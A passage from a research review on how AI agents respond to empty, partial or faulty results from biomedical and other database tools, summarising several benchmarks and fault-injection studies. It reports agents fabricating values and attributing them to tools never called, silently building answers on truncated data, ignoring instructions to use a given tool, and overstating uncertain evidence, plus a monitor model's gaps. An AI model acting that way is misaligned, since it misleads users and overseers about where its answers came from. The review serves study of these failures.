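How often agents change their queries without justification is unknown. One search of arXiv and one of PubMed found no study that deliberately gave empty results to agents using gene databases, knowledge graphs or literature tools and scored their query changes, assumptions and conclusions. Situational Intelligence's *Addressing challenges in agentic retrieval of structured data from biomedical databases* (2026), a short notice of an article published in August, warns that incomplete or irreproducible retrieval can distort assessments of variants and treatments, but it gives no study design or results.

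The closest study is *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Nasri, Gurev and colleagues, 2026), which tested six agents on retrieving virus sequences from NCBI Virus, a US government portal to public records of viral genomes. Luebbert (2026) presents the same work in *Paving the way for agents in biology*, a post on Anthropic's website. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the tests, and one of the researchers works at Anthropic.

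NCBI Virus is hard for agents to use because many of its filters exist only on the website. A program has to combine several APIs, collect the results page by page and apply the remaining filters itself. The researchers wrote 120 requests covering 40 pathogens, each with one to nine filters, such as host, country, collection date and sequence length. They ran every request by hand on the website to get the correct number of sequences, which ranged from 0 to 3,226. They gave each request to each agent three times and counted an answer as correct only if it matched that number exactly.

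The two GPT agents and two of the Claude agents could search the web and run Python code. The other two were Biomni, a biomedical agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and Edison Analysis, a commercial research agent. In a second round, the researchers told all six to use *gget virus*, a program they had written to reproduce the website's filters the same way every time.

| Agent | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with gget virus |
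|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

Without gget virus, accuracy dropped sharply when a request had more than three or four filters. Agents returned too few sequences when they stopped partway through a large set of results, and too many when they applied filters incorrectly. *Evaluation of search-enabled pretrained Large Language Models on retrieval tasks* found similar difficulty in an older model, GPT-4o, which lacked the domain knowledge to interpret and filter results from PubChem, a database of chemicals.

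#### One request, three answers

Luebbert describes one request for Zaire ebolavirus sequences from human patients in Africa, collected between January 1 and June 20, 2014. The sequences had to meet a minimum length and a limit on unreadable bases, and could not come from samples grown in a laboratory. The correct number was 266. With the same prompt each time, Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106 sequences in the first run, 15 in the second and 5 in the third.

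The researchers then used each set to estimate when the outbreak's viruses last had a common ancestor, a standard way to date an outbreak's start. The manually retrieved set gave January 2014, in line with earlier research. The 106 sequences from the first run gave April 2014. This set looked plausible but had no sequences from Guinea, where the epidemic began. The other two sets were visibly incomplete, and one gave 1922.

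Sequences retrieved by Sonnet 4 were also used to look for mutations in the parts of the virus that two antibody treatments bind to. The first run came close to the manual result, the second missed most of the mutations, and the third highlighted different ones.

Neither publication gives the queries from these runs, so the cause of the differences is unclear. The low counts suggest missing pages or overly strict filters more than a broadened search. But counts don't reveal whether the agent retrieved the right sequences or knowingly dropped a condition from the request. Luebbert attributes most of the variation across the benchmark to infrastructure shortcomings. The study therefore shows that identical requests can lead to very different data, but not that the agents changed their queries without justification.

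Repeating a request isn't a reliable check either. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 for stability, where 1 means the same count in all three runs, yet about 9% of its answers were wrong. In most of those cases, it must have returned the same wrong count in every run.

#### True and false zeros

Some of the benchmark's requests have a correct answer of zero, so it is more relevant to empty results than its subject suggests. Nasri and colleagues recorded correct and incorrect zeros as separate outcomes, but they show the share of each only in a chart and don't analyze what agents did when an intermediate query returned nothing.

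One of their examples shows how a false zero can arise. A request for certain influenza A sequences from Korea has three correct matches, but their location field is empty and their region field contains only "Asia". The country appears in the virus names, as in "A/Korea/426/1968(H2N2)". A search of the location field alone would miss all three. Searching the names as well would be justified because the target is still Korean sequences. Accepting every sequence from Asia would not be a justified change.

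The program gget virus makes the first of these changes automatically. When a fault causes an API to reject a filter for certain viruses, the program also removes the filter, downloads a larger set and applies the same filter locally, so the final result still meets every condition in the request. An agent that removed the filter without reapplying it would be answering a different question from the one asked.

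Even with gget virus available, GPT-5.2-pro ignored the instruction to use it and went back to other APIs in 25 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in two. The most common remaining error was applying a second, incorrect filter to the program's correct results. These are the study's clearest cases of agents changing a search without a reason in the task. Nasri and colleagues don't report whether the agents disclosed the changes, although the GPT and Claude agents had to briefly describe their methods in each answer.

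The accuracy figures are limited in two ways. The researchers excluded runs that ended without a usable count, so declining to give a number would not have lowered an agent's accuracy. They also treated the website's count as correct, although the website can miss records. In a separate HIV example, the website's protein filter was case-sensitive and found 274 records, while gget virus found 309.

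### Stopping at a partial answer

An agent can also change its query too little. Chen and colleagues studied this with OpenBioLLM, a system of cooperating agents that answers genomics questions from databases at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). One component chooses a tool, another checks whether the retrieved information is sufficient, and a third writes the answer. If the information is insufficient, the system tries again. All components ran on versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024.

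The researchers manually sorted the errors from 12 tasks with 50 questions each. Nine tasks needed one kind of lookup, and three needed a chain of lookups. Their counts add up as follows:

| Type of error | Single-lookup tasks | Chained tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong API | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong parameter, such as the search term or database | 0 | 26 |
| Misunderstood question | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficient information from the tools | 81 | 8 |
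| Stopped too early | 0 | 2 |
| Scoring problems | 13 | 1 |

Insufficient information accounts for 89 of the 134 errors, but 49 of those come from a single task, which asks where a DNA sequence lies in the human genome. The system's score on that task implies that it usually named the right chromosome but the wrong position. In an earlier test of the same task, the researchers found that NCBI often returned positions from a different version of the reference genome than the benchmark used, which likely explains the wrong positions here. In those cases, the tools did return a result, and the system reported a position that was correct for the other version.

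Only two errors count as stopping too early. Both occurred in a task that asks for every alias of a gene, where the system found some aliases and didn't search for the rest.

Early stopping was a bigger problem for tool-using agents with a 32-billion-parameter model than for those with a 14-billion-parameter model. In one task, which asks for the function of the gene associated with a genetic variant, the larger model often stopped after the first lookup and gave a vague answer. The smaller model couldn't find enough information in the first lookup, so it continued to the second and gave a fuller answer. In another task, which asks for the chromosomal locations of the genes linked to a disease, the larger model often tried to read both the genes and their locations from a summary in OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders, instead of looking up each gene. This produced incomplete or inaccurate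 results.

Scores fell from 0.85 to 0.78 on the first of these tasks and from 0.79 to 0.69 on the second, but the larger model scored higher on the alias task, at 0.91 against 0.85. With 50 questions per task, these differences amount to a few answers each, so they don't establish that larger models are worse at this. Still, a partial result can stop an agent when an uninformative one would have made it continue.

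A short list of results can have the same effect. OpenBioLLM's predecessor retrieved only the top 5 or 10 records, so the right record could be left out when the model didn't request sorting by relevance. This happened when it looked up the location of the gene RGS16. Repeating the search with results sorted by relevance is about as safe as a query change can be, but the agent first has to suspect that the list is incomplete.

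### Repeating the same call

*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,780 scientific tools and 259 tasks in physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences. Only 32 tasks were in the life sciences, so the findings are mostly about other fields. GPT-5 solved 41.3% of the tasks with an average of 3.4 tool calls, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, solved 23.4% with an average of 16.6. Across all the models, the number of calls correlated weakly with success (−0.18), but the records of individual runs show that weaker models often got stuck in loops.

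The researchers also examined 6,617 tool errors. At the median, models responded to only 32.9% of them. They refined the parameters in 6.6% of cases and successfully switched to another strategy in 15.3%. They avoided repeating an identical call 35.7% of the time, which means they sent the same call again about 64% of the time.

These figures are about errors that came with a message. After an empty result, an agent might repeat the call because nothing indicates what to fix, or it might take the empty list as the answer and stop.

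One task in the benchmark does involve a tool that returned nothing. The models had to use a compound's mass spectrum, a chart of the masses of its molecules and their fragments, to work out how many chlorine atoms it contains. Chlorine has two common isotopes, so its compounds produce paired peaks, and the ratio of their heights indicates the number of chlorine atoms. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking called the peak-finding tool 11 times with different thresholds and never got a peak. It then called another tool, which converts a ratio into a number of atoms, and correctly answered one.

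The published record doesn't show where that ratio came from. The model could see the spectrum as an image and may have read the ratio from it, or it may have guessed. The benchmark marks the answer correct either way. Changing the threshold was a justified response to finding no peaks, but a user would need to know that the ratio did not come from the peak-finding tool.

On the same task, GLM-4.6V called the peak-finding tool for 31 rounds and got identical results. It then sent calls with no arguments for another 17 rounds and reached the 50-round limit without an answer.

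### Drifting away from the task

An agent can make many different calls and still fail because it has moved away from the question. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, studied this with 327 retail tasks, such as finding the status of a refund. The agents had to search among 1,665 tools for the ones they needed. Like TxAgent's search for breast cancer proteins, the tasks require chains of lookups in which each result supplies the input for the next.

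Gemini-3.1-Pro was the most accurate of the ten models, at 77.1%, and GPT-5.4 reached 51.9%. The researchers classified the failed runs of four models by whether each call produced a new value that could lead to the answer. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures and 71.3% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's, the agent made some progress, then made an unhelpful call and made no further progress. Across the four models, the agent resumed progress but still did not finish in only 3.0% of failures.

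In failed runs, agents had already found a tool that could have moved the task forward before 78.0% of their unhelpful calls, but they tended to choose from the tools they had found most recently. A biomedical agent with the same tendency might resolve an alias correctly, get an empty result, find a related gene in a later search and continue with that gene instead. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

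The researchers also replaced some necessary tools with faulty ones. Some returned an error message. Others performed a related function, such as returning the status of an order instead of a refund, which resembles the change of relation in the Kabuki example. A third group returned a useless value without warning, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund. When only one route to the answer remained, the silent failures reduced accuracy the most in all four models. An empty list is less conspicuous than "tuna" because it is also a normal response from a working tool.

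Recovery was especially difficult when it required a long detour. When the only remaining route was the longest one, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 11.4%.

Longer searches did not always bring higher accuracy. Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 58 turns per task, about three times as many as Gemini-3.1-Pro, but was 25 percentage points less accurate. GPT-5.4 failed on about 48% of the tasks, and most of these failures can't have come from running out of turns. It averaged 23 turns out of a permitted 100, so at most 23% of its runs could have reached the limit.

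When an agent in the version with faulty tools was about to stop with a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues told it to keep exploring, up to five times per task. Most models gained less than five percentage points. In real use, nobody would know that the answer was wrong, so the instruction would also reach agents that had searched properly and found nothing. It could push them to make the kind of substitution that produces a false "yes".

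## Do agents fill the gap with what they already believe about the biology?

After an empty result, an agent can also stop searching and answer from prior knowledge of biology. Much of that knowledge is correct, but a user who asked for a database lookup needs to know which parts of the answer came from the database.

### Three ways prior knowledge enters an answer

Suppose a user asks what a gene database records about BRCA1, and a faulty wrapper returns an empty list. Most models could correctly write without any tool that BRCA1 helps cells repair broken DNA, and that inherited faults in it raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer.

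An agent can present what it already believes as *openly labelled background*. If a search for BRCA1 returns nothing, for example, the agent reports that the database returned no record, then adds what it knows about the gene and says that this comes from general knowledge. This is useful for well-established facts that are unlikely to have changed. It can also reveal a fault, because a broken query is much more likely than a gene database having nothing on BRCA1. It is less useful for facts that change, such as a drug's approval status, and for exact identifiers, which models recall badly.

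If an agent trusts its query and its source, it should also state its background belief with less confidence after an empty result. In the earlier calculation, an empty result from a good source cut the probability of an association from 90% to 31%.

An agent can also fill the gap with prior knowledge without saying so. Suppose a variant is extremely rare in gnomAD but not absent, and a tool returns null for the disease's inheritance pattern. If the agent assumes the disease is recessive, it will count PM2 as evidence that the variant is pathogenic, which would be a mistake if the disease is dominant. If the answer gives only the final classification, readers can't see that the agent guessed the inheritance pattern.

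A *fabricated retrieval* is a claim that an agent attributes to a tool when no tool returned it. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) describes two small models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, that completed no tool calls on tasks that required them. Some of their answers still began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values. The evidence is clearer for glm-4-9b, because the software that reads mistral-7b's output may have missed its calls. Neither model had received an empty result, but the false attribution would look the same to a reader if one had.

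### Why a well-studied gene hides the error

What an agent says about BRCA1 is likely to be right whether the agent labels it as background knowledge or attributes it to the database, so a test that grades only the final answer would pass both versions. For a gene that few papers mention, the model has little to recall and may guess from the gene's name or its better-known relatives. That guess is more likely to be wrong, and anyone who checks will find nothing to support it.

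A benchmark made up of famous genes can therefore miss many answers that have no evidence behind them. This is inferred from how such a test scores answers, not from a measured difference between famous and obscure genes. Users face more risk with obscure genes, because they are less likely to recognize a wrong answer about one.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) reports a real case in which an agent's correct knowledge masked a missing source. The agent stated that an mRNA vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited an article by its PubMed number. The figure was roughly right, and the agent named the right trial, but the PubMed number belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. A reader who already knew the figure would have had little reason to open the link.

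### Experiments in which a tool returned nothing

In fault-injection studies, researchers deliberately make a tool fail and record what the agent does. Two such studies included an empty result, though neither used biomedical databases.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents on 30 tasks that involved files, SQL databases, a local web server and a command line. The researchers injected nine kinds of fault, such as a timeout, a denied permission or a locked database, and gave each task another route to the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the final answers from 2,100 runs. The label "fabricated" covers any wrong or unsupported value that the agent stated as fact, and "honest failure" includes runs that gave no answer.

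| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

The type of fault mattered more than the model. When the tool returned partial data, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. When the operating system refused permission to read a file, 15.3% ended in fabrication and 78.1% in honest failure. The 38.3% figure is diluted by the many runs in which the fault never fired or left the data unchanged. If all the fabrications came from the 223 runs that received degraded data, the rate among those runs was about 56%.

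In the mechanism Kaynar and colleagues call *silent ingestion*, the agent accepts faulty data as soon as it receives them and builds its answer on them. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. In 91% of runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once.

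The researchers also found that agents fabricated in 7.0% of runs where they retried a visibly failing call three or more times, compared with 20.7% of runs where they retried once or not at all. This doesn't show that retrying makes agents more honest. Runs with partial data never produce a visible failure, so they all fall into the second group and raise its rate.

Many of these errors don't involve prior knowledge. The $32,000 figure came from real rows that the tool returned, so this error is more like the truncated database searches described earlier than an agent reciting what it remembers about a gene.

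An empty result was not one of the nine faults, but the researchers tested it separately. In 27 tasks, they intercepted the same call and varied only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 114 of 324 runs after misleading partial data, in 64 after a valid empty result, and in 52 after a message that the data were unavailable. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Empty results were therefore much safer than partial data in this experiment, but about one in five runs with an empty result still ended in a wrong or unsupported answer.

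#### Records that no model could remember

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made up every record, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. One of their 1,024 questions asks for the latest hemoglobin value of patient PT-55217, who doesn't exist. This is an extreme version of the obscure gene, because any value a model gives must be unsupported.

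The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. The researchers forced it to call a tool and returned the same unusable reply every time it retried. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's reply couldn't support, or if it declined to answer but blamed an invented policy or limitation. Their main analysis covers 688 questions, 86 for each of eight types of failure.

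When the prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. The rate was zero when the tool's reply had an error status, 8.1% (7 of 86) when the result was empty, and 45.3% when the tool replaced the value with the placeholder "[REDACTED]". Repeating a placeholder as if it were the answer counted as dishonest, so the last figure doesn't mean that the model invented a value that often.

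The same categories produce a different pattern in the two studies:

| What the tool returned | Kaynar and colleagues: fabricated | Sethi and colleagues: dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Empty result | 19.8% | 8.1% |
| Incomplete data | 35.2% | 3.5% |

The difference in the last row probably comes from how the incomplete data looked. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the requested value, so the model could see that the value was missing. The partial data in the other experiment looked complete. An empty list from a gene database also shows no sign that anything is missing.

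The 8.1% may also be lower than the rate for a biomedical agent. In the paper's example of an empty result, the tool returns the message "Query executed, no rows returned", which many wrappers leave out. Of the three other models in the study, the two smaller ones had higher absolute rates.

Both studies count invented values and false answers of "zero" or "none" as failures. Their published failure rates for empty results don't separate the two.

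Sethi and colleagues found only one response in 5,111 that gave a value with a warning. Agents have no useful general knowledge to offer about a fictional patient, so this doesn't show how often they would label background knowledge about a real gene as such.

#### A second model that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor, a second, stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that supervises the agent. Once an error appears, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent submits its final answer, ordinary code checks whether its main values appear in any tool output and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor prompts the agent to restate it. Sonnet then checks whether the remaining answers address the original question. The agent can revise a rejected answer once.

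An earlier version of the final check asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. It performed badly, so the researchers moved most of the check into code. Of the earlier version's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

Across all nine faults, the monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. It helped much less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, it never acted, because no error had appeared. The monitor also lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of correct answers by 5.7 percentage points, while lowering its fabrication rate by 6.9 points.

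The researchers didn't test the monitor on empty results, but its design suggests what it might miss. The code check should catch a remembered number that appears in no tool output. But an empty result contains no error to activate the monitor, and many biological claims, such as "this protein inhibits that pathway", contain no number to check. A false zero could also pass, because counting the rows in an empty list gives zero.

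### When the tool's answer contradicts memory

Soni tested what models do when a tool returns a value that conflicts with what they probably learned. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 750 are traps and 250 are general questions that need no tool. In one illustration, a tool returns a share price of $247.83 when the training data would suggest about $180. None of the traps returns an empty result.

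Grok-4.3 did best of the 19 models, calling the tool and using its value faithfully in 86.3% of traps. Seventeen of the models called the tool and then ignored its value in only 0.7% to 5.5% of traps, but they skipped the tool altogether in 11.8% to 28.5%. The other two, both Llama-3.1 models, ignored the value more often, and the smaller one did so in 30.4% of traps.

Models therefore seem more likely to answer from memory without calling the tool than to ignore the value it returns. Not all skipped calls are answers from memory, though, since the category also includes refusals and malformed calls. The low rate of ignored values also depends on strong instructions. The finance prompt tells the model to treat the tool's value as the truth even if it contradicts what the model remembers. It also tells the model to report an empty result rather than fill the gap, but none of the traps test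 that rule.

Models ignored the tool's value most often in finance, where the median rate across the 17 models was 12.2% by a strict automatic check, compared with 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models may use familiar prices and ratios instead of the tool's value. If so, agents could also rely on what they remember about a famous gene, and they would do so more after an empty result, when they have no returned value to compare with their memory.

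### Biomedical agents that answer without evidence

The closest biomedical evidence comes from studies that measure what agents cite and how often they use their tools, but don't deliberately introduce tool faults. Jeong collected 12,553 unsolved biomedical research questions, such as whether drugs that improve the brain's waste clearance could slow Alzheimer's disease. Agents could use ten tools, including PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov and ChEMBL. Jeong's benchmark doesn't separately test how agents respond to empty results.

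Three open models produced 4,863 citations, and only about 35, or 0.7%, had invented identifiers. About 15% of GLM-5.1's citations didn't exist, a much higher rate than for the other two models. Most of the identifiers it invented were clinical trial registration numbers given "based on training knowledge", so they were prior knowledge or guesses presented as retrieved records.

Citing a real but irrelevant paper was far more common. A judge model compared each claim with the cited paper's title and abstract and found that 15.9% of the real citations didn't support the claim. A second judge put the figure at 10.6%, and a preliminary check by people without medical expertise flagged fewer. A wrong citation also doesn't prove that the claim came from memory, because the agent might have found the right paper and then copied the wrong number.

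On a harder set of 525 questions, taken mostly from documents that set research priorities, GLM-5.1 used no tools for 65% of questions and DeepSeek-V4 used none for 62%, compared with 22% for Qwen3.6. These figures don't show how often the models answered from memory, because most of the responses without tools could be non-answers. GLM-5.1 made no real attempt to answer 69% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V4 made none for 62%.

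The results on a broader set of 1,969 questions are easier to interpret. DeepSeek-V4 used no tools on 31.3% of them but left only 0.8% unattempted, so it must have answered at least 30% without looking anything up.

Taking the tools away made little difference to scores on the 657 hardest questions. GLM-5.1 solved 26.6% with tools and 30.8% without them, and GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% with tools and 60.8% without. GLM-5.1 did at least as well without tools even on the criteria that required real cited evidence. As in the BRCA1 case, a good score doesn't show that the agent retrieved anything. The scoring checklists can also penalize an agent for falsely claiming that its tools returned nothing.

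#### Clinical images and reports

*MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 107 clinical tasks involving scans, pathology slides and reports. The agents had five tools, for jobs such as describing an image or extracting its text. The test did not include empty results.

In one task, agents had to identify which methods a figure shows for detecting cancer that has spread to the sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes that drain a tumor. The reference solution extracts the figure's labels and finds a standard tissue stain (H&E) and two molecular methods, RT-PCR and Southern blotting. GPT-5.4 skipped the tools and answered "IHC + RT-PCR". IHC, which uses antibodies to mark proteins, is a common way to look for cancer cells in lymph nodes, so the answer is plausible as general medicine but wrong for this figure. Qwen3.5-9B had the extracted text but ignored it and described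 unrelated clinical procedures.

The researchers attribute such errors to agents answering too early and using medical knowledge unrelated to the evidence. In 99.2% of runs, agents made fewer tool calls than the reference solution. But 64.2% of runs also had interface or protocol errors, so many agents may have stopped because of those errors rather than a preference for answering from memory.

Skipping the tools could even improve accuracy. GPT-5.4 scored 60.7% when it saw the image and had no tools, but 31.5% when it had to manage the tools itself. The first score doesn't reflect memory alone, because the model could still read the image. Still, an agent judged only on accuracy would have had good reason to answer directly, leaving the user without a record of where the answer came from.

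### Trusting the tool too much

When a tool does return a value, agents often accept it even when it is wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as file systems, share trading and travel booking. The 1,920 trials included three types of fault that produced an error message and one that silently corrupted the result, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. None of the faults was an empty result.

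Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message but only 58.8% of trials with a corrupted value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. The figures are based on what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counts as having missed it.

Some of the corrupted values were implausible, such as a fuel level greater than the capacity of the tank. Catching that error takes a little background knowledge, so an agent told to set aside everything it knows would be less likely to do so. Similarly, a biomedical agent might send an invented KEGG code and get back a valid record for another compound. If it knows roughly what the right compound is, it might notice the mismatch.

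The evidence on whether more reasoning helps is mixed. Kraishan found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families but were more likely to change their next action. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kaynar's experiment is better evidence about reasoning itself because it changed one instruction and kept the model the same. Kraishan's comparison is more relevant to someone choosing between two models.

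Telling a model to rely on its tools can also backfire. When Sethi and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to base its answer on the returned value, dishonest responses rose from 10.2% to 14.1%, although a stricter version produced 12.1%. In the three other models, the original instruction raised fabrication by 6 to 17 percentage points, likely because it gives the model no approved response when the tool returns no usable value.

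Soni's benchmark rewards agents for trusting the tool over their prior knowledge, because the correct response to each trap is to repeat a value that conflicts with what the model probably learned in training. This is a sensible test for share prices, which change daily, but a poor guide to handling an empty list, where trusting the tool can mean treating the lack of a record as a finding. For example, an agent that gets no results for BRCA1 might report that the gene has no known link to cancer, despite having correct prior knowledge of the link.

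## Do agents draw firm conclusions from absent evidence?

An agent that treats an empty list as a finding can word it in several ways, and some of them go far beyond the lookup. In the earlier example, an agent searched a database for a link between the gene KDM6B and Kabuki syndrome and got an empty list. It could then give any of these answers:

| Answer | Subject | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
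| "No record was found in this source" | One search | The search worked, and the answer gives its source, terms and filters |
| "No association is known" | What researchers have reported | Searches, under every name, of sources that would contain the link if anyone had reported it |
| "There is no association" | Biology | Studies that looked for the link and were large enough to detect it |

An empty list shows only that the database has no record of a link. To conclude that no link has been reported, an agent also needs to search the literature, because a curated database can lag years behind the papers. The agent also needs to date that conclusion, since someone may report the link next month.

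The third answer needs data that most databases don't hold. Suppose researchers sequenced KDM6B in 300 patients with Kabuki syndrome and found no harmful variant. If the gene caused 1% of cases, the chance of this result would be about 5% (0.99^300). The study would therefore be good evidence that KDM6B causes less than about 1% of cases, but it couldn't rule out a rarer link, and a careful version of the third answer would include that limit.

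An agent can also answer a firm "yes" because a record is missing. If it searches for reasons not to do something, such as a rule against a payment or a warning against a drug, and finds none, it may conclude that it can go ahead. None of the experiments described here scored biomedical agents on the three answers in the table, but several tested whether agents treat a question as settled when information is missing.

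### Treating an unknown value as "no"

In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) reduced the problem to a small table. In one version, five candidates each have several yes/no fields, and a candidate qualifies only if every field is YES. One field is marked NOT_SUPPLIED, which the prompt defines as unknown, not false. The model may make one tool call to look up the value. It must either name the only candidate that qualifies or answer that the evidence doesn't establish one.

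Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, made the tool call in 469 of 512 runs. In 39 runs it answered without the call, and in 33 of those it named a candidate even though the missing value could have changed the answer. These unsupported claims were uncommon, at 6.4% of all runs, but they made up 85% of the answers given without the call.

In one run, Qwen identified that the missing field could decide whether a second candidate qualified. It then excluded that candidate because it couldn't confirm the field as YES, and named the other one. Applied to KDM6B, the same reasoning would treat "no record was found" as "there is no association".

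Bronder then restored each of the 33 runs to the point just after the unsupported answer and added a tool response. Three versions of the response differed by a single character:

- When the response showed that the evidence didn't establish the answer, the model withdrew it in all 33 runs.
- When the response supported the answer, the model kept it in all 33 runs.
- When the response reached the right field but gave no value, the model also kept its answer in all 33 runs.

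The third response resembles an empty result, and it never led the model to reconsider. But the model had already committed to an answer in these runs, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would conclude if its first lookup returned nothing.

In a separate test of 64 cases, 21 ended in an unsupported claim. Eleven of those claims happened to be right, so grading only the final answers would have missed about half of these errors. When an automatic rule requested the missing value after each unsupported claim, the model corrected the 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones.

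A second model of similar size, Gemma 4 31B, made the tool call in all 512 runs and never made an unsupported claim. Both models ran on a local setup with artificial tables, so the 6.4% is not an estimate for agents in general.

### Lost uncertainty in health conclusions

Medical evidence often exists but is weak. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, may conclude that the evidence on a treatment is "very uncertain". This means the treatment may or may not work, so both "it works" and "it doesn't work" would overstate the evidence.

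*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, a benchmark built from 9,214 Cochrane reviews. Each review's objective becomes a question, and the reviewers' conclusion is the reference answer. The researchers tested agents on 268 reviews too recent to be in the models' training data. In the main condition, they filtered the search tools so that agents couldn't copy the review and had to work from other studies.

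Software split each answer into single claims, and a judge model compared them with the review. Depending on the system, between 45% and 84% of answers contained at least one claim that contradicted the review. A score from 0 to 1 combined accuracy and coverage. The main comparison covered eight systems, mostly from 2025, and the best of them, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, which is still low.

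The researchers examined 20 agent logs to see where the errors arose. Eighteen had faults in how the agent put the evidence together, such as overstating the certainty of "very uncertain" evidence or reporting an effect size found in no source. Six had faults in searching or choosing sources. An agent can therefore retrieve the right studies and still leave out the uncertainty when it writes its conclusion. The 18 logs include several kinds of error, so they don't show how often agents do this.

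Jung and colleagues also tested three consumer products without the filter, so the products could find the review. Their answers still contradicted it on at least one fact 51% of the time for OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, 56% for Google AI Overview and 59% for Google AI Mode.

These figures are based on a strict standard, because one wrong detail is enough for a paragraph to count. The labels are also uncertain. Two doctors who checked a sample of facts for accuracy agreed on only 69% of them, and the judge model agreed with each doctor about as often. The combined score is also flawed, because a true statement that the review doesn't mention lowers it, just as a false one would.

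### Evidence that agents gather and then ignore

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how agents use results while they work. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains, mostly in chemistry and materials science. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which date from 2024 and 2025.

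For a sample of the runs, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step of the agent's written record, or trace, as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a change of belief and so on. They then looked for patterns in the labels:

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent gathered a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and didn't test it | 53% |
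| The agent revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

These are shares of traces in which a pattern occurred, so the 68% doesn't mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence. The 53% doesn't mean that about half of the final answers were unsupported either, because an agent can state a hypothesis without presenting it as a conclusion. Some of the ignored results probably didn't matter, since unused results were more common in routine workflow tasks (82%), where agents generally did well, than in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses (60%).

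In other tasks, a negative result can be good evidence of absence. In one set, the agent must identify metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching what happens. If adding chloride produces no white solid, the solution contains little or no silver. An agent that ignores this result loses that evidence, so the weakness could make its conclusions too cautious as well as too firm.

Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what determined success. Of the variation their statistical model explained, 41.4% came from the language model's reasoning ability, which they measured with separate questions, and 30.1% from the task and its scope. Only 1.5% came from the *scaffold*, the software that formats the prompts and runs the tool calls. They conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix the reasoning.

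That conclusion is broader than the comparison supports. The researchers compared only two scaffolds, which ran the model in similar loops, so the 1.5% means only that switching between those two made little difference. Neither scaffold checked whether the agent's answer was supported and requested the missing value if it wasn't, as Bronder's automatic rule did. The researchers' stronger evidence is that giving agents part of an earlier successful run didn't help much on the harder tasks until it included nearly all the steps.

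### Acting without the decisive record

An agent that can issue refunds or change records can act on a firm conclusion without stating it. Lin, Cao and colleagues tested this in *From Evidence to Action* (2026) with 656 simulated cases in six fields, including 98 in healthcare operations. They ran the agents on five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with two scaffolds per model.

In 131 of the cases, the agent had to collect the required evidence and then take exactly one action. Depending on the model and scaffold, the agent acted too early in 37% to 67% of the runs in which it took an action. When agents did collect everything first, nine of the ten model-scaffold combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time, so the main weakness was deciding when they had enough evidence.

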